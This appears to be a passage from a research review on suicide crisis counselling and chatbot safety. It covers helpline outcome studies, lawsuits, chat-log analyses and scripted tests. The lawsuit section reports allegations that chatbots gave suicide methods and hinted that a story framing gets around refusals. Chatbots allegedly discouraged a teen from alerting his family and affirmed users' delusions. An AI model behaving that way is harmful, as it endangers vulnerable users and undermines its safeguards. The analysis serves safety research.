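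Estimates of how often counselling helps can depend heavily on whom researchers ask. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec's Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform* reports that 82.6% of the 259 suicidal users who answered a survey said they felt better after contact with a counsellor. Counsellors thought the user felt better after only 56% of 4,573 contacts. Satisfied users may have been more likely to answer the survey. But counsellors were unsure whether the user felt better in a third of the contacts, and 85% of their definite answers were positive, so some of the gap may reflect how hard it is to tell how somebody feels from what they type.

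Despite these problems, the interviews and the monitored calls produced similar findings. Outside raters and callers have different biases, but both linked better outcomes to a warm, engaged counsellor who worked on the problem with the caller. The ASIST trial adds some experimental support for exploring reasons for living, one of the items under safety work.

### The referral result

In the 2025 study, the 49.1% of callers who said they had received a referral for mental health services did no better than the others on any of the three outcomes. This result is awkward for chatbot developers, since giving a phone number or recommending a therapist is the easiest response to standardise. But it doesn't prove that referrals are useless.

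The study could have missed a moderate effect. The interval for the odds ratio for later suicidal thoughts runs from 0.60 to 1.35, so the data are consistent with anything from a 40% reduction in the odds to a 35% increase.

Counsellors may also be more likely to refer callers at higher risk. In a study of the Veterans Crisis Line that Hoffberg and colleagues reviewed, 77% of calls from higher-risk callers ended in a referral, compared with 49% of calls from lower-risk callers. If the same was true in 2025, referred callers were already more likely to have suicidal thoughts again. Of those who had been extremely likely to act on their suicidal thoughts, 51.6% had such thoughts again, compared with 27.9% of those who had not been at all likely to. Gould and colleagues chose not to adjust for risk at the time of the call, because lowering that risk is part of what counsellors try to do. The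 greater risk among referred callers could therefore have offset a real benefit of referral.

Another result from the same interviews shows how such comparisons can mislead. Half of the callers who were already seeing a mental health professional had suicidal thoughts after the call, compared with a third of the rest. This is probably because people in treatment have more persistent problems, and few people would take the difference as evidence that treatment makes people suicidal.

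Referrals also need time to work, and callers have to follow them up. Thirteen days is often too short to get an appointment. In an earlier Lifeline study that Spahn and colleagues describe, 44% of callers with a referral went on to use mental health care. Others had problems with money, the services or their own attitudes to treatment. The 2025 study didn't measure whether callers used the services, and it counted referrals back to a professional the caller already had.

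The result undermines the idea that the referral is what makes a call helpful. Every caller in the study had a conversation, with or without a referral, and callers who had better conversations tended to have better outcomes. A chatbot's hard stop in effect replaces the conversation with a referral. The study didn't test that, so it provides no evidence that a hard stop would help.

Researchers can also assume that referrals are valuable when they define success. The Veterans Crisis Line study counted a call as a success if it ended in a resolution or a referral to a local provider, and by that standard 84% of calls succeeded. A service could raise its success rate under this definition by referring every caller. Many callers aren't looking for a route to other services. *Users' Perspectives on Crisis Helplines in Relation to Professional Mental Health Services* explains that helplines often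 present themselves as a short-term step towards professional care, but many people use them as a regular source of support. Volunteers at Samaritans saw this as dependence and discouraged it.

### Typed conversations

Text and chat services are the closest human equivalent to a chatbot, because the counsellor can't hear the person's voice and either side can take time over a reply. People who use them may be more suicidal than callers. Almost 84% of those who used the Lifeline's chat service reported current or recent suicidal thoughts before the chat, while silent monitors identified about 23% of its callers as suicidal on the day of the call or the day before. The two figures come from different measures, so the true gap may be smaller.

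Gould and colleagues report that, in their earlier surveys, about two-thirds of suicidal people who used the Lifeline's chat service found it helpful, as did nearly 90% of people who texted Crisis Text Line, a separate American service staffed by volunteers. On each service, nearly half of the suicidal users said they were less suicidal by the end of the conversation. Many people evidently found the conversation helpful without becoming less suicidal, so a developer can't tell from satisfaction ratings alone whether users became less suicidal. Texters with more severe depression, anxiety or isolation reported worse results.

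*Hanging in the Balance* (2025) analyses 1,000 Crisis Text Line conversations, half of which ended when the texter stopped replying. The researchers identified these conversations mainly from the counsellor's last message, which might say that the counsellor hadn't heard from the texter for a while. A texter who stops replying may have fallen asleep, lost patience or come to harm. These texters are also unlikely to fill in a survey, so the published ratings probably make the services look better than they are.

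*Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services* reports interviews with 39 young American adults who had experienced suicidal thoughts, some of whom had never used a crisis text service. They liked the privacy and the chance to edit what they wrote, but disliked how unspecific many of the conversations were.

Dutch researchers found something similar in a much larger set of conversations. *The Most Effective Interventions for Classification Model Development to Predict Chat Outcomes* (Salmi, 2024) used data from 6,903 people who contacted 113 Suicide Prevention, the national helpline. Before and after the chat, each person rated nine statements, such as "I feel trapped" and "I have the desire to live". Salmi and his colleagues trained a language model to predict from the text whether the total score had improved. They picked out the counsellors' messages that most influenced its predictions,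 and two psychologists from the helpline described what the counsellors were doing in them.

In chats without improvement, the counsellor most often ended the chat early by redirecting the person to a doctor, another helpline or the emergency services. In others, the counsellor replied slowly because they were handling several chats at once, or pasted in standard lists of coping tips or websites. In chats with improvement, counsellors praised something the person had done, showed empathy, and suggested practical steps that fitted the person's situation. Less often, they asked open questions or asked what the person wanted to do.

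Much of what the Dutch helpline's psychologists described in the unsuccessful chats resembles a poor chatbot reply, with a stock list, a link and a suggestion to go elsewhere. But the model classified only 68% of chats correctly, when guessing would have got about half right. The direction of cause is also unclear. Counsellors sometimes ended a chat early because the person was unsafe, and such a person might well have shown no improvement whatever the counsellor wrote. The successful chats have the same problem. Salmi notes that some of the influential messages in them were counsellors thanking people for a compliment, which didn't cause the improvement.

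Praise has some support from a Canadian study of a text helpline, cited by Salmi, in which reinforcing a strength or a positive action predicted better scores. But the praise has to be for something that helps the person live, since Melchert-Dinkel's approval of Nadia Kajouji's decision to die was also positive reinforcement.

A conversation can be friendly without including any discussion of suicide. Mokkenstorm and colleagues coded chats from the same Dutch service in 2016 and found no discussion of suicide in many of the segments, although people contact the service to talk about it.

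### Whether to listen first

Earlier studies disagreed about whether counsellors should mainly listen or mainly help solve problems. Cox, Wojcik and colleagues (2021), in *How the helping process unfolds for clients in suicidal crises*, suggested that the better approach might depend on the stage of the conversation. They coded 269 chats between suicidal adults and a Canadian crisis centre. They counted reflecting feelings, restating and reassuring as listening, and they counted giving information or guidance and asking closed questions as problem-solving. A direct question about suicide would therefore probably count as problem-solving.

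The coders judged 202 chats resolved, meaning the person had clearly become less suicidal or distressed or had otherwise responded well, and 67 unresolved. Both groups began with roughly 85% listening and then moved towards problem-solving. The resolved chats kept moving that way, and the longest ended with about 91% problem-solving. In the unresolved chats, the shift slowed, stopped and then partly reversed.

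Problem-solving made up 37% of the whole conversation in resolved chats and 33% in unresolved ones. A test that scored only the overall mixture would barely detect the difference in timing.

Cox and colleagues think counsellors in the unresolved chats may have moved to solutions too quickly, noticed that the relationship was strained and gone back to listening. Some people may also have rejected every suggestion, leaving the counsellor little to do but listen. The evidence for this late reversal comes from few conversations, since it appeared after about 60 turns and the average chat had 31. The study also excluded chats shorter than 30 minutes, so it can't show how quickly a counsellor should move on when somebody has little time or patience.

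Two analyses of Crisis Text Line conversations fit the same sequence. In *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations* (2016), counsellors typically explored the problem before discussing what to do about it, and conversations went better when the texter's perspective changed. In *Empath* (2026), texters' distress tended to fall after counsellors gave information, made suggestions or offered reassurance, with the largest average fall after information. Questions and restatements didn't show the same pattern, but the researchers don't conclude that they are ineffective. Counsellors often use them to find out what is wrong, before the person has had a chance to calm down. A chatbot trained to produce whatever comes just before distress falls could learn to give advice without first asking the questions that make it useful.

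Training counsellors in a particular style doesn't always help either. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* compared Dutch counsellors trained in motivational interviewing, which tries to draw out a person's own reasons for change, with counsellors who worked as usual. People in both groups improved on several measures, with no significant difference between the groups. The trained counsellors mostly used the right techniques, but only 48% of what users said about change was in favour of it, against a benchmark of 78%. A model could also easily learn the techniques without achieving their intended effect.

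### Callers at imminent risk

Counsellors need a different approach when a caller may be about to attempt suicide. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2016), by Gould, Lake and colleagues, draws on 491 reports collected from 132 counsellors at eight centres in 2012. Counsellors filled in a report after each call in which they judged the caller to be at imminent risk. The researchers left "imminent risk" undefined because they wanted to see how counsellors applied the Lifeline's policy in practice.

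On 76.4% of these calls, the caller agreed to at least one step to stay safe. Callers agreed to do something themselves, such as work on a safety plan, on 43.6% of calls, to accept a follow-up call from the centre on 28.9%, to involve somebody who could help keep them safe on 25.5%, and to let the centre send emergency services on 19.1%. Counsellors sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation on 24.6% of calls, almost the same rate as in Drapeau's later national figures. Some calls involved both agreed and imposed steps. On 39.1% of calls, the counsellor thought the danger had fallen enough that nobody needed to send help.

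How well the caller engaged with the counsellor made a large difference:

| Caller's engagement | Agreed to at least one step | Counsellor acted without consent | Danger fell enough that no rescue was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (351 calls) | 87.2% | 18.2% | 47.3% |
| Low (121 calls) | 49.6% | 53.7% | 19.0% |

Good engagement may help a counsellor find a voluntary solution, but people who are drunk or have already begun an attempt are also harder to engage. The counsellors rated engagement themselves after deciding what to do, so they might have remembered a caller as uncooperative partly because they had overruled that caller.

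Rates of intervention without consent also seem to have depended on who answered the phone. Volunteers intervened without consent on 42.7% of their imminent-risk calls and paid staff on 23.7%. Volunteers may have received different calls or been more cautious. Their higher rate does not simply mean they were worse at the job, since a Canadian study described by Spahn and colleagues found no significant difference in callers' outcomes between volunteers and paid staff.

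Under the Lifeline's policy, involuntary rescue is a last resort. An unexpected police visit can be traumatic and stigmatising, and may discourage the person from asking for help again. It could also discourage people who have never called. The young adults who discussed crisis texting saw anonymity as one reason to use it, and felt that losing their anonymity during a conversation would leave them vulnerable. According to Gould and colleagues, counsellors deciding whether to send a rescue also have no good empirical basis for recognising imminent risk.

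Yet doing too little is also dangerous. On 33 of the calls in the 2007 monitoring project, the caller was already attempting suicide. Raters knew of emergency services being sent on six of these calls, and on eight others the caller changed their mind. The other 19 ended with no observed reduction in the danger. The Lifeline introduced its imminent-risk policy partly in response to findings like this. In the 2012 reports, emergency services went to 76 of 99 callers who were attempting suicide, and 30 of the 99 agreed to it. The change is large, although the figures aren't exactly comparable because raters and counsellors record calls differently.

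The case for involuntary rescue is therefore fairly strong when an attempt is under way and the person won't accept help, and much weaker when a counsellor is only worried. None of these studies compared people who received an unwanted rescue with similar people who did not, so they can't show how many lives such rescues save or how many people they drive away from crisis lines.

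## Real chatbot conversations: lawsuits and chat logs

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. In August 2025, the company claimed more than 700 million weekly users, including 67.7 million in the United States, according to the plaintiffs' petition that led to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). If the 0.15% and 700 million figures are right, roughly a million people a week were having such conversations. The 988 Lifeline has averaged about 110,000 contacts a week since it opened, and not all of those concern suicide.

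### How good the numbers are

OpenAI's estimate is rough because software has to pick out rare conversations from a huge number of ordinary ones. The software flags about 1,500 of every million users. If it wrongly flagged one in a thousand users who had only ordinary conversations, about 1,000 of those 1,500 would be false alarms. It also misses people who use euphemisms. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off between false alarms and missed cases, and warns that its figures may change substantially as its methods improve.

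The 0.15% covers only suicidal planning or intent, which correspond roughly to the upper grades of the Columbia scale, so a user who tells ChatGPT only that they wish they were dead may not be counted. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent.

Such figures can vary widely with the definition used. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, used a language model to classify 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. When they counted only conversations in which a real person explicitly sought help for a psychological problem, 0.21% were about mental health. When they counted any conversation that touched on mental health, the figure was 4.90%, 23 times as high. Human reviewers checked a sample of 370 conversations and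 disagreed with about a third of the model's positive labels. The study has no separate figure for suicide. People who know their chats may become public are also probably more guarded.

Most people still seem to prefer human help. In *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked 58 people with significant depression or anxiety where they would turn if they had suicidal thoughts. They were less likely to choose a chatbot than friends and family or professionals. But their willingness to use a chatbot was unrelated overall to their willingness to use those other sources, and after adjustment for general help-seeking, those more willing to use a chatbot were less willing to approach friends. The study is small and measured intentions, not behaviour. If the pattern holds, some people who confide in chatbots don't confide in friends or clinicians.

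*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, a larger survey, similarly found that 19.2% of young respondents had used a chatbot for mental health advice, and 63.3% of those users had told nobody. Nearly 92% of users rated the advice at least somewhat helpful, but as with crisis lines, satisfaction doesn't show that users were any safer.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

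Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide in Florida in February 2024. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, an app where users chat with fictional personas. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. Her lawyers call it the first wrongful-death suit in the United States against an AI company.

Garcia alleged that the characters engaged her son in romantic and sexual role-play and presented themselves as real people. She said he withdrew from his family as he became dependent on them. She also alleged that one character asked whether he had a suicide plan and, when he said he had doubts about it, replied that this was no reason not to go through with it. In their last exchange, he wrote that he could come home to the character, and it urged him to do so.

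The character's responses were inconsistent. In an earlier exchange that newspapers published, it told the boy not to talk like that and said it wouldn't let him hurt himself. Its final message didn't mention death, and "come home" on its own reads as a line of romantic fiction. But it could have meant something else to someone who knew what he had written before, and the lawsuit depended partly on whether the company should have designed the app to recognise that.

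Character Technologies denied liability and argued that the First Amendment protected the conversations. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* (2025) reported that in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether the law would then provide a remedy, so the ruling did not find that the app had caused the death. Meetali Jain, one of Garcia's lawyers, said in Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability* that the ruling recognised a grieving mother's right of access to the courts.

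In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no court will decide that question in her case. Character.AI had already announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a Californian high school student, died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. The complaint quotes his chats at length, and the Raines allege that over several months ChatGPT did the following:

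- It told him that many anxious people find comfort in imagining an "escape hatch", which the Raines regard as validating his wish to die.
- It gave him information about suicide methods, and suggested that he could get around its refusals by saying the request was for a story.
- When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign for his family to find, so that somebody would stop him, it asked him not to. It said their chat should be the first place where someone really saw him.
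- When he worried that his parents would blame themselves, it told him that he didn't owe them his survival, and later offered to help him write a note.
- It carried on talking, although OpenAI's own systems had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm. The Raines point out that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material automatically and chose not to do the same here.

The alleged reply about the sign is the most troubling of these by the standards of crisis-line practice. He was ambivalent and thinking of a way for somebody to intervene. A 988 counsellor would have treated his family as people who might help keep him safe. The reply about his parents weakened a reason for staying alive, as did Michelle Carter's assurance to Conrad Roy that his family would accept his death.

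OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said that a full reading of the chats showed ChatGPT directing him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts going back several years before he first used it. It also said he had broken its terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm and require under-18s to have a parent's permission.

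Both accounts of the chats could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line 100 times and still, in other messages, discourage a boy from telling his family. Readers can learn little about the rest of the conversation from the number of referrals, and callers in the 2025 crisis-line study who received a referral did no better than those who didn't. OpenAI's point about the boy's earlier suicidal thoughts, which Carter's lawyers also made about Roy, matters more because it bears on whether he would have died anyway.

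In *Helping people when they need it most*, published the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might give a crisis number when someone first mentions suicide but, many messages later, produce an answer it should not. The admission is about the product in general, not this death, but it describes the kind of failure the Raines allege.

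### The suits that followed

In February 2026 a judge joined the Raine case with eleven others against OpenAI, which OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, counted about two dozen suits in July, when lawyers predicted at least 50 and a process lasting years. By 1 December Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco had 33 coordinated suits before him, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Not all of them concern a death.

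One of the 33 comes from the father of Mathias Habib, who lived in Lebanon and died by suicide in April 2026, aged 15. The father alleges that after his son mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and raised dark existential ideas unprompted. In late March, Mathias asked it whether he should kill himself. The suit alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services, and that it romanticised the deaths of ancient philosophers. The suit also alleges that on 22 April ChatGPT helped him schedule social media posts to appear after his death, at his request.

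Research on human counselling supports some of these allegations more than others. A chatbot that helps somebody prepare messages for after their death, without asking what they intend to do, ignores about as clear a sign of intent as a user can give. The father also faults ChatGPT for not ending the conversation, but the crisis-line studies don't support such a hard stop, and crisis lines themselves rarely send emergency services.

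Other plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT separated users from people who might have helped. The parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died by suicide, say it encouraged him to isolate himself from other people, according to a client alert by the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) reports that a Canadian mother sued in June 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicide.

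Other lawsuits allege that ChatGPT contributed to users' delusions. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then died by suicide. His estate alleges that ChatGPT fed his belief in conspiracies against him and, in a passage quoted by Courthouse News, cast him as "a warrior with divine purpose". Her estate has sued separately over her death. OpenAI asked a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the suit over Soelberg's suicide because the two cases overlap, but Seeborg refused in April 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling concerned only which court should hear the case. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports that a Californian man with bipolar disorder, who survived, alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt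 suicide.

In these cases, a chatbot might never say anything about suicide that looks wrong on its own. If a user believes he is being hunted and the chatbot agrees, that agreement may harm him before suicide comes up. A safeguard that detects only suicidal language would miss this.

States have also sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Florida sued in June 2026 and eight more states sued on 14 October. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. Their examples of harm include the products promoting suicide, assisting it and failing to discourage it. Florida's attorney general has also opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, according to the lawyer Gary Rinkerman (2026). No prosecutor appears to have brought a chatbot company to trial over a user's suicide.

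### What the plaintiffs have to prove

The families' claims are easier to prove than manslaughter in some respects. The families don't have to show that a company was reckless by the standard used to convict Carter, or that a chatbot overpowered the user's will.

| Claim | Who brings it | What they must prove about the conduct | Link to the death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manslaughter, as in *Carter* | Prosecutors | Wanton or reckless conduct | Caused it, beyond reasonable doubt |
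| Negligence | The injured person or their family | Failure to take reasonable care | Caused it, more likely than not |
| Strict product liability | The injured person or their family | A defective design or an inadequate warning, even if the company was careful | Caused it, more likely than not |
| Consumer protection | Usually a state | Unfair or misleading business practices | Generally no need to prove that a particular death resulted |

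Under California law, a product's design can be defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. The petition to coordinate the cases lists the features the plaintiffs object to: a memory that stores intimate details, human-like expressions of empathy, a tendency to affirm whatever the user feels, constant prompts to continue, and availability at all hours. The lawyers also fault ChatGPT for missing opportunities to help when a user expresses ambivalence about suicide.

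Several of these features would be good qualities in a crisis counsellor. Empathy predicted better outcomes on monitored calls, and people value crisis lines because they answer at night. The plaintiffs therefore need to show more than ChatGPT's warmth and constant availability. They need to show that the combination of features is dangerous or that a safer version was available.

Strict liability applies to products and not to services, so the parties dispute which one ChatGPT is, with OpenAI arguing that it is a service. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that courts have typically treated software as a service, which favours the company. But Conway held in *Garcia* that an app can be a product where the claim concerns defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. Her ruling doesn't bind Californian courts, and the question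 was still open in the coordinated cases at the start of December 2026.

If OpenAI wins that argument, the negligence claims remain, and they will probably depend on causation. The families have to persuade a jury that the person would probably have lived if the chatbot had behaved differently. Written logs will help because the jury, unlike the *Carter* court, will be able to read the decisive exchange. Jurors will still have to infer how it affected someone who may have been suicidal for years.

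In suits filed in October 2026, some families allege manslaughter and deliberate encouragement of suicide as well as negligence (Gibson, 2026, *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*). A private plaintiff can't prosecute anyone, but in California the breach of a criminal statute can help to prove negligence in a civil case. Intent will be difficult to prove because the families generally say OpenAI wanted people to keep using its product, whereas Melchert-Dinkel and Morant wanted somebody to die.

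### Is a chatbot's reply protected speech?

Character Technologies argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the characters' output, regardless of who or what wrote it. Judge Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights. But she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech.

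Conway's doubt is understandable, since free-speech law usually protects people who have something to express, and nobody at the company chose those sentences. There is also a strong argument for protecting chatbot output. People have a right to read as well as to speak, and a government that could regulate that output freely could decide what millions of people may learn about politics or medicine. Because of the settlement, no appeal court will review her view in that case.

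Whether chatbot output counts as speech matters most for claims about what the chatbot said. A complaint that an app failed to check users' ages, or let a child talk for hours without a break, is about design and would probably survive even if the output is speech. A complaint that the chatbot validated a wish to die is about the content of a conversation, so the company could defend itself with the Minnesota Supreme Court's reasoning in *Melchert-Dinkel*, though that reasoning wouldn't protect detailed instructions.

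### What SB 243 requires

California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025 and in force since 1 January 2026, regulates "companion chatbots", meaning systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. A general assistant like ChatGPT could meet the definition if people use it as a companion, though companies may dispute this.

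As enacted, the law bars operators from offering such a chatbot without a protocol to prevent it from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. Operators must publish the protocol, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. Operators must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors or encouraging them to engage in sexual conduct. Starting in July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

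A similar New York law, in force since November 2025, also requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a crisis service. Another California law, AB 316, bars defendants from using the defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

SB 243 would have addressed some of Garcia's allegations, such as the sexual role-play and the lack of reminders. It does less about the wording of replies. A chatbot that gives a crisis number and then agrees that life is hopeless has made the referral, although its operator could still be in breach for failing to prevent the agreement. The annual reports will track referrals, which are easy to count but weakly connected to outcomes. Cautious operators may also read "preventing content about suicide" broadly and train chatbots to avoid the subject, although the experiments on direct questions give no reason to do so.

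### Logs from users who reported harm

Lawyers choose which passages to quote in a complaint, whereas researchers with complete logs can count how often a chatbot responded well or badly. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained logs from 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots or whose families did. The logs came through a survey, a support organisation and journalists. One of the users died by suicide while messaging with the chatbot.

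The logs contain 391,562 messages, too many to read closely, so the researchers used a language model to label each message with up to 28 codes. It flagged 81 messages in which a user seemed to express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Two researchers read all 81 and confirmed 69. Then they looked at what the chatbot wrote shortly afterwards:

| What the chatbot did after a suicidal message | Share of cases | Approximate number out of 69 |
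|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the painful feelings | 66.2% | 46 |
| Discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help | 56.4% | 39 |
| Encouraged or facilitated self-harm | 9.9% | 7 |

A chatbot could do more than one of these, so the rows overlap. The most common response was one that Gould's callers might have called connection. But in more than 40% of cases, the chatbot neither discouraged self-harm nor referred the user to anyone else. When users expressed violent thoughts about other people, it discouraged them only 16.7% of the time. Developers may have put more work into handling suicide than violence.

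The last row is serious but hard to interpret. Moore and colleagues define the underlying code as giving methods or guidance that enable self-harm, which is assistance, but they also describe the result as encouragement, which calls for a different remedy. The researchers checked every suicidal message by hand but only a sample of the labels on the chatbots' replies. Across all codes, the model's labels matched the human majority 77.9% of the time. With about seven cases, a few wrong labels would change the figure a lot. The 69 messages may also come disproportionately from a few people.

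The study is more informative about how these conversations develop. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it back within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message, though this may be because people already attached to a chatbot both send such messages and stay longer. The finding is consistent with the families' claim that attachment and long conversations go together. OpenAI admitted that its safeguards were weakest in long conversations.

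About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o and 12% with GPT-5. OpenAI has since superseded both, and current models may respond differently from how these two responded to the users in the logs.

### An audit of a mental health chatbot

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 randomly chosen conversations with Ash, a chatbot that Slingshot AI built specifically for mental health support. Half of the conversations were from September 2025 and half from December. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI.

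The Ash chatbot is meant to offer crisis resources when somebody needs them, and a separate classifier checks for signs of suicide or self-harm. The researchers wanted to know whether the chatbot had responded properly in conversations the classifier missed. They had a language model read every conversation four times, and it flagged 800 as possibly involving suicidal thoughts or self-injury. The classifier had already caught 456 of these. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. The chatbot had given crisis resources in 77 of those 80, and the three failures all involved self-injury without suicidal thoughts.

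The language model could have missed conversations too, so clinicians read a random 600 without knowing how it had labelled them. Six contained suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. With no failures in 600 conversations, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.5%, or one in 200. That is half the rate of the risk itself, which appeared in one conversation in 100, so the random sample alone is weak evidence that Ash rarely fails someone at risk, and the 80 confirmed cases are better evidence.

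These results are much more favourable than those of Moore and colleagues, but the two studies can't be compared directly. The Ash study sampled all users of a specialised product, while Moore and colleagues recruited people because something had gone wrong, mostly with a general-purpose chatbot. The studies also counted different things. Ash passed if it gave crisis resources, whatever else it wrote.

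One of Ash's three failures shows the weakness of that standard. A user wanted to self-harm, and the chatbot talked them through the urge without giving a hotline number. The user left feedback saying they felt much better and the urge had gone. The auditors' rules required them to count this as a failure, but a crisis counsellor might have been satisfied with the conversation. In another of the three, the chatbot got the user to commit to contacting a person but didn't mention a hotline.

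The audit also shows that software can easily miss a disclosure. One user had explained a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours for how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in this code, the classifier did not flag the messages. Estimates that rely on software, including OpenAI's, presumably miss some similar users.

### Why none of this gives a rate of harm

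Complaints and volunteered logs can prove that a chatbot behavior is possible. If the quoted messages are genuine, a widely used chatbot discouraged a 16-year-old from letting his family find out, and developers must prevent that however often it happens. Logs also show the order of events, which bereaved relatives can't supply from memory, such as whether the chatbot's tone changed before or after the user's.

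Like the prosecutions, the lawsuits and chat logs can't show how common such replies are. A user who felt suicidal, talked to ChatGPT and came to no harm has no reason to call a lawyer or join a support group. Journalists also favor cases that ended in harm. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of press reports, describes the crises in those reports as rare but severe.

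Because so many people use chatbots, a death after a conversation is also weak evidence that the conversation caused it. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 67.7 million weekly users in the United States died at that rate, about 9,500 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Many of those people would leave chat histories, some of which would mention suicide.

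By the same arithmetic, a small number of lawsuits is not reassuring. If ChatGPT raised the suicide rate among those users by 1%, about 95 more of them would die each year, nearly three times the number of coordinated suits. Nobody could detect that increase in national statistics, or the decrease if ChatGPT instead lowered the rate by 1%.

Clinical case reports have the same limits. *AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort* is an audit of 28 patients in Nigeria, three of whom reported worse suicidal thoughts after a chatbot seemed to reject or invalidate them. A refusal meant to protect someone could also feel like rejection. But three patients' accounts can't show whether the chatbot made them worse or whether they felt rejected because they were already getting worse.

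To estimate harm, researchers would need both conversations that ended well and ones that didn't, a way to learn what happened to the users, and a comparison between people who received different replies. Companies have the conversations and could set up the comparison, since they routinely change how their models respond. Moore and colleagues recommend that companies share anonymised data with independent researchers, including borderline conversations after which nobody reported harm.

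## Tests of chatbots with scripted users

In scripted tests, researchers choose the user's side of the conversation, so they can give every chatbot the same test and don't have to rely on cases that went wrong. The results vary widely, though. One model had the highest overall score in one test but behaved harmfully at least once in nearly half of its conversations in another.

### How a scripted test works

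A scripted test begins with a message in which a simulated user discloses something, such as a wish to be dead. The chatbot replies, and the user sends another message. In the simplest tests, researchers write all the user's messages in advance. This keeps the comparison between chatbots fair, but the user may ignore a question the chatbot has just asked. In other tests, a language model plays the user from a written profile that includes an age, a history and a level of risk. This is more lifelike, but two chatbots may have quite different conversations.

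Clinicians or a language model then score each reply against a rubric, with criteria such as asking about suicide or naming a crisis service. Criteria can have different weights. A reply that meets two criteria worth 20 and 10 points but misses two worth 10 and 5 earns 30 of the 45 points, or 67%. Clinicians can't score tens of thousands of replies, so most researchers use a language model as the judge and compare a sample of its decisions with human ratings.

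### What chatbots do when the user refuses help

Most earlier tests checked whether a chatbot refers a suicidal user to outside help. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the user declines the referral. Many real users would probably decline too. Only a minority of people who see a crisis line's details while searching online about suicide go on to call, and people with more severe symptoms tend to be less willing to seek help.

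In September 2026 the researchers ran 2,550 conversations, 150 with each of 17 chatbots from eight companies. They adapted 15 opening messages from the Columbia scale, five expressing passive ideation, five active ideation and five intent. Once the chatbot had recommended outside help, the user declined, beginning with "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." If the next reply still included a referral, the user declined again, up to ten times. When the referrals stopped or the user reached that limit, the user asked to talk about something else and sent ten messages about medieval history.

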